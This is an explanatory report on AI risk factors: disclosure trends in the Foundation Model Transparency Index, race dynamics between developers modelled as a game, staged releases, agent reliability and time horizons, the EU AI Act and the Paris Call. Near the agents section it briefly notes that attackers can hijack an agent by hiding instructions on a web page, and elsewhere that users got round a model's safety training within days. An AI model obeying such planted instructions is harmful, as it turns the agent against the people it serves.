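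The interim report lists the difficulty of tracking how people train, deploy and use AI as a separate risk factor. It says that tracking helps to detect misuse, and that industries such as cars and medicines rely on widely accepted standards that AI lacks. How hard tracking is depends on how a developer releases a model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log every request, and disclosing those logs would solve much of the problem for outsiders. If a software vendor builds the model into a hiring product, the developer may see the requests without knowing who relies on the answers. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can copy and alter the model, and disclosure would help very little because nobody can count the copies or recall them.

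### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how the models are used. It does not measure whether the models are safe. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. In this edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

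The drop in the average score overstates how much transparency declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the criteria and made several stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Of the companies the team contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

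Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training. In 2025 it did not, and no change of criteria explains that. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency.

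Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot tell how much contamination raised the test scores. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't fill these gaps. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all published the parameters of their main models and still scored below average for disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models with public parameters and found that none came with the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. An auditor of these models therefore has white-box access but not outside-the-box access. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's parameters, data and training code,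 which shows that full disclosure is possible.

Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets rules on transparency, copyright and safety for general-purpose models. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers can comply, and for the most advanced models it covers assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

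The California law does little about training data, one of the largest gaps in the index. The EU's rules do more, because they cover model documentation and copyright. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher in the index than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign in the first place. The 2026 report said in February that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect companies' risk management or the harm itself.

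## Competition, fast release and slow regulation

A company that tests for longer or lets auditors in gives its rivals time to get ahead. This competitive pressure is one of four risk factors in the interim report that involve speed. The others are rapid spread, AI agents and slow regulation.

### Why competing developers might neglect safety

The argument starts from the fact that building a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 2024, while serving one more customer cost little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 a year to run for each user. The first year costs $102 per user with 10 million users, but only $12 with 100 million. The company with more users can charge less or spend more on its next model. This may produce a winner-takes-all market, where one company captures most customers even if they only slightly prefer its product. Having the best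 model early is then very valuable, so developers hurry, spend too little on safety, and hesitate to adopt strict standards alone because that would put them behind.

A hypothetical game shows why good intentions may not be enough. Developers A and B each choose to test a new model for longer or release it now, and the table gives their scores.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
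| A tests longer | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A releases now | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

A penalty of 2 points for early release changes the better choice from releasing now to testing. Releasing now scores 2 if the other developer tests and 0 if it doesn't, while testing still scores 3 and 1 in the same two cases. Any penalty above 1 would work if it were certain. If a regulator catches only one early release in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

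The developers might also both keep testing without a regulator if they expect to compete repeatedly. Suppose each tests until the other releases early, and then releases early in every later round. The first to release early gains one point in that round and loses one in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a winner-takes-all market may leave no later rounds, and the arrangement fails if the developers can't see what their rival is doing.

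Formal models reach similar conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a disaster that would hurt both. The firms keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. A large enough shared danger therefore deters racing as a penalty would, but moderate dangers, and large ones that the firms underestimate, do not.

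Competition discourages some kinds of safety work but not others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that a company will invest in responsible development until the money would earn more elsewhere. A bank won't buy a chatbot that invents account balances, so fixing that fault is profitable. But stopping strangers from using the chatbot to plan a cyberattack mostly benefits people who will never be customers, so a company under competitive pressure has more reason to cut this kind of work.

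### How well the premises hold up

Two of the economic premises look weaker than they did in 2024. Serving users costs more when a model does a lot of computing for each answer, a technique the January 2025 report (Bengio et al.) called "inference scaling". No company has taken the whole market, either. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026) cited Alphabet's figure of over a billion monthly users for Google's app.

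Even so, the pressure may not have eased, because a company with two close rivals may have more reason to hurry than one with a comfortable lead. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

The January 2025 report acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, so it draws on other industries, such as early aviation. It notes that concern for reputation can favour safety. Evidence from other industries is mixed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that Ford faced growing competition from imported cars in the 1960s, when its president liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell". But *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises a study of modern aviation that found little evidence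 that competition would overwhelm safety as airlines automate. A crash at one airline frightens passengers away from all of them. Reputation probably protects people less well from AI, because few victims of an AI-written scam can tell which model wrote the message.

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's latest models had days to test them, when they had once had months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but automation can't so easily replace a red team, which needs time to learn how a model fails.

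Companies' safety policies also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate.

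Developers wrote such clauses themselves, which is good evidence that they find it hard to commit alone. The clauses are also defensible, because a company prevents little harm by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from another company's model. But each company decides for itself whether a rival's actions trigger the clause, and it has a commercial reason to decide that they do.

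*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in a laboratory, where participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Unlike companies, the participants had no lawyers, customers or safety staff to answer to, so the result is weak evidence of how often companies would do this. It does suggest watching the companies in third and fourth place at least as closely as the leader.

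Competition also restricts what outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Newsroom America reported the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

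### Countries that compete through weak rules

The interim report applies the same argument to governments, which might attract AI companies with lax regulation, as some have attracted factories with weak labour law. Suppose A and B are in different countries and only A's country imposes the penalty of 2. A now tests and scores 1, while B releases without testing and scores 4. A is worse off than with no rules, when it scored 2, so it has a good argument to make to its government against the penalty. The public has one developer that tests instead of none, but the one that doesn't has the larger share of the market.

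A jurisdiction with a big market can get around this problem by regulating the models sold there. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer can avoid the rules only by giving up European customers, which is expensive for a company that needs many users to cover its costs. A small country has much less leverage because a developer loses fewer customers by leaving its market.

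### Faults that reach everyone at once

OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, about twelve times the 100 million that ChatGPT had soon after its launch, though the comparison is rough because the newer figure covers all the company's products. An update that harms one user in 10,000 would harm 10,000 people at the earlier scale and 120,000 at the newer one.

Rapid spread worsens several risks at once because a single update can bring a biased hiring tool, bad medical advice and a new way around the safeguards to every user within hours. According to the January 2025 report, users took only days after the release of OpenAI's o1 model to find ways around its safety training.

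Developers can slow the spread by releasing updates in stages. If OpenAI first gave a faulty update to 1% of its users, or 12 million people, the same fault would harm about 1,200 of them before the company could withdraw it. Their use would also reveal rare problems that no laboratory test could. A staged release has little downside when the product runs on the developer's own servers, though it gives a rival a few more days.

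Fixing faults after release works less well for open models, those with public parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. But many more people can look for faults and repair them, and according to the interim report, customised versions may not share a flaw in the original. These benefits apply to accidents rather than deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards will not install the repair. How much an open release adds to the danger of misuse depends on what criminals could already do with a closed model or a search engine.

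### AI agents

Agents save time and money by reducing human involvement, which also removes the person who might have noticed a mistake. The interim report linked them to accidents, malicious use and loss of control, but called them unreliable at tasks with many steps.

That judgement was likely to date quickly, because a small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make a useless agent useful. An agent that must get 100 steps right, and gets each one right 99% of the time, completes about 37% of its tasks. At 99.9%, it completes about 90%. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software, the best score was 2% in October 2023, 26% when the interim report appeared and 42% by the January 2025 report.

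By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

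The interim report's description of agents no longer fits well-defined software work, although a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. The description fits better for work where success is hard to check. Newsroom America attributes this gap to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success and is hard to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam points out that the horizon OpenAI measures in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

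Better agents are not automatically safer. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 20 wrong. A clerk who knows this checks them all and catches every error. A later version gets only two wrong, so the clerk stops checking and the company makes two incorrect payments. The company may still benefit overall because it saves the clerk's time, but that depends on how much the two payments cost. A more reliable agent is also more useful to fraudsters. Attackers can also hijack someone else's agent by hiding instructions on a web page that it will read.

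### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The interim report warned that a legal remedy might be out of date by the time it took effect. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 developed this into the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before there is much evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, and a bad rule can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to it. If they wait, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

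These two mistakes do more harm when they can't be undone. A legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule, though slowly, but nobody can recall an open model once it has been released. This favours acting early on irreversible releases and being more patient elsewhere.

According to the January 2025 report, frameworks similar to capability thresholds or safety cases may ease the dilemma. Thresholds let a government wait, but only if tests detect the danger in time. With safety cases, the developer bears the consequences of missing evidence, which may keep harmless products off the market because nobody knows how to prove they are harmless.

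### The EU's rules as a test

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties on these models began to apply in August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission could enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, and developers had until August 2027 to make older models comply.

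The EU could first impose fines three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. At METR's doubling rate, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in the year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement. The claim that regulation lags has held up well in this case, even though the EU was among the quickest to legislate. As of December 2026, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how it will use them.

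The rules also show how early regulation can become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so treats it more strictly, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest training runs of 2023 had already used about five times that. Inference scaling has since made training compute a poorer guide to capability, because a model can also improve by computing for longer when answering a question. The lawmakers foresaw some of this and let the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. Much of the practical detail is also in the code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute.

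The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Whether this works like the penalty in the game depends on how likely the company thinks a fine is and how much it would gain from an early release. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would probably worry a large developer more than a fine.

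### The Paris Call

Governments can sign a declaration much faster than they can pass a law. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, one of which was Bengio's organisation, LawZero. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

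The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, maintain ways to shut them down (including during training and internal use), and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, because the text sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. In the two-developer game, it would barely change the scores, apart from some embarrassment for a company that broke its word. The declaration's most useful part may be the shared evaluations and incident reports, because mutual restraint depends on each developer knowing what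 the others do. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both include verification among the urgent priorities, but the version on the Canadian site omits the word. Even good verification among the signatories would not show them what Google or a Chinese developer was doing.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. Much of the worry about slow regulation assumes instead that the effects arrive as fast as the capabilities. Two of them made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity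 and the internet.

Medicine is Kapoor and colleagues' main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass clinical trials that take years. They ask whether trials could be faster without being less safe, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

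Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence that the technology is less advanced than the charts suggest. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They have a stake in this outlook, because they were announcing a new research organisation built around it, but they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a labour ministry has more time than METR's chart suggests, because employers need years to reorganise work around a new tool. A security agency gains less time. A hospital must retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers before it benefits from AI, while a criminal attacking its computers can use AI without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues accept that capable models will be widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital could test its backups and plan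 how to treat patients while its computers are down, without waiting for an AI law.
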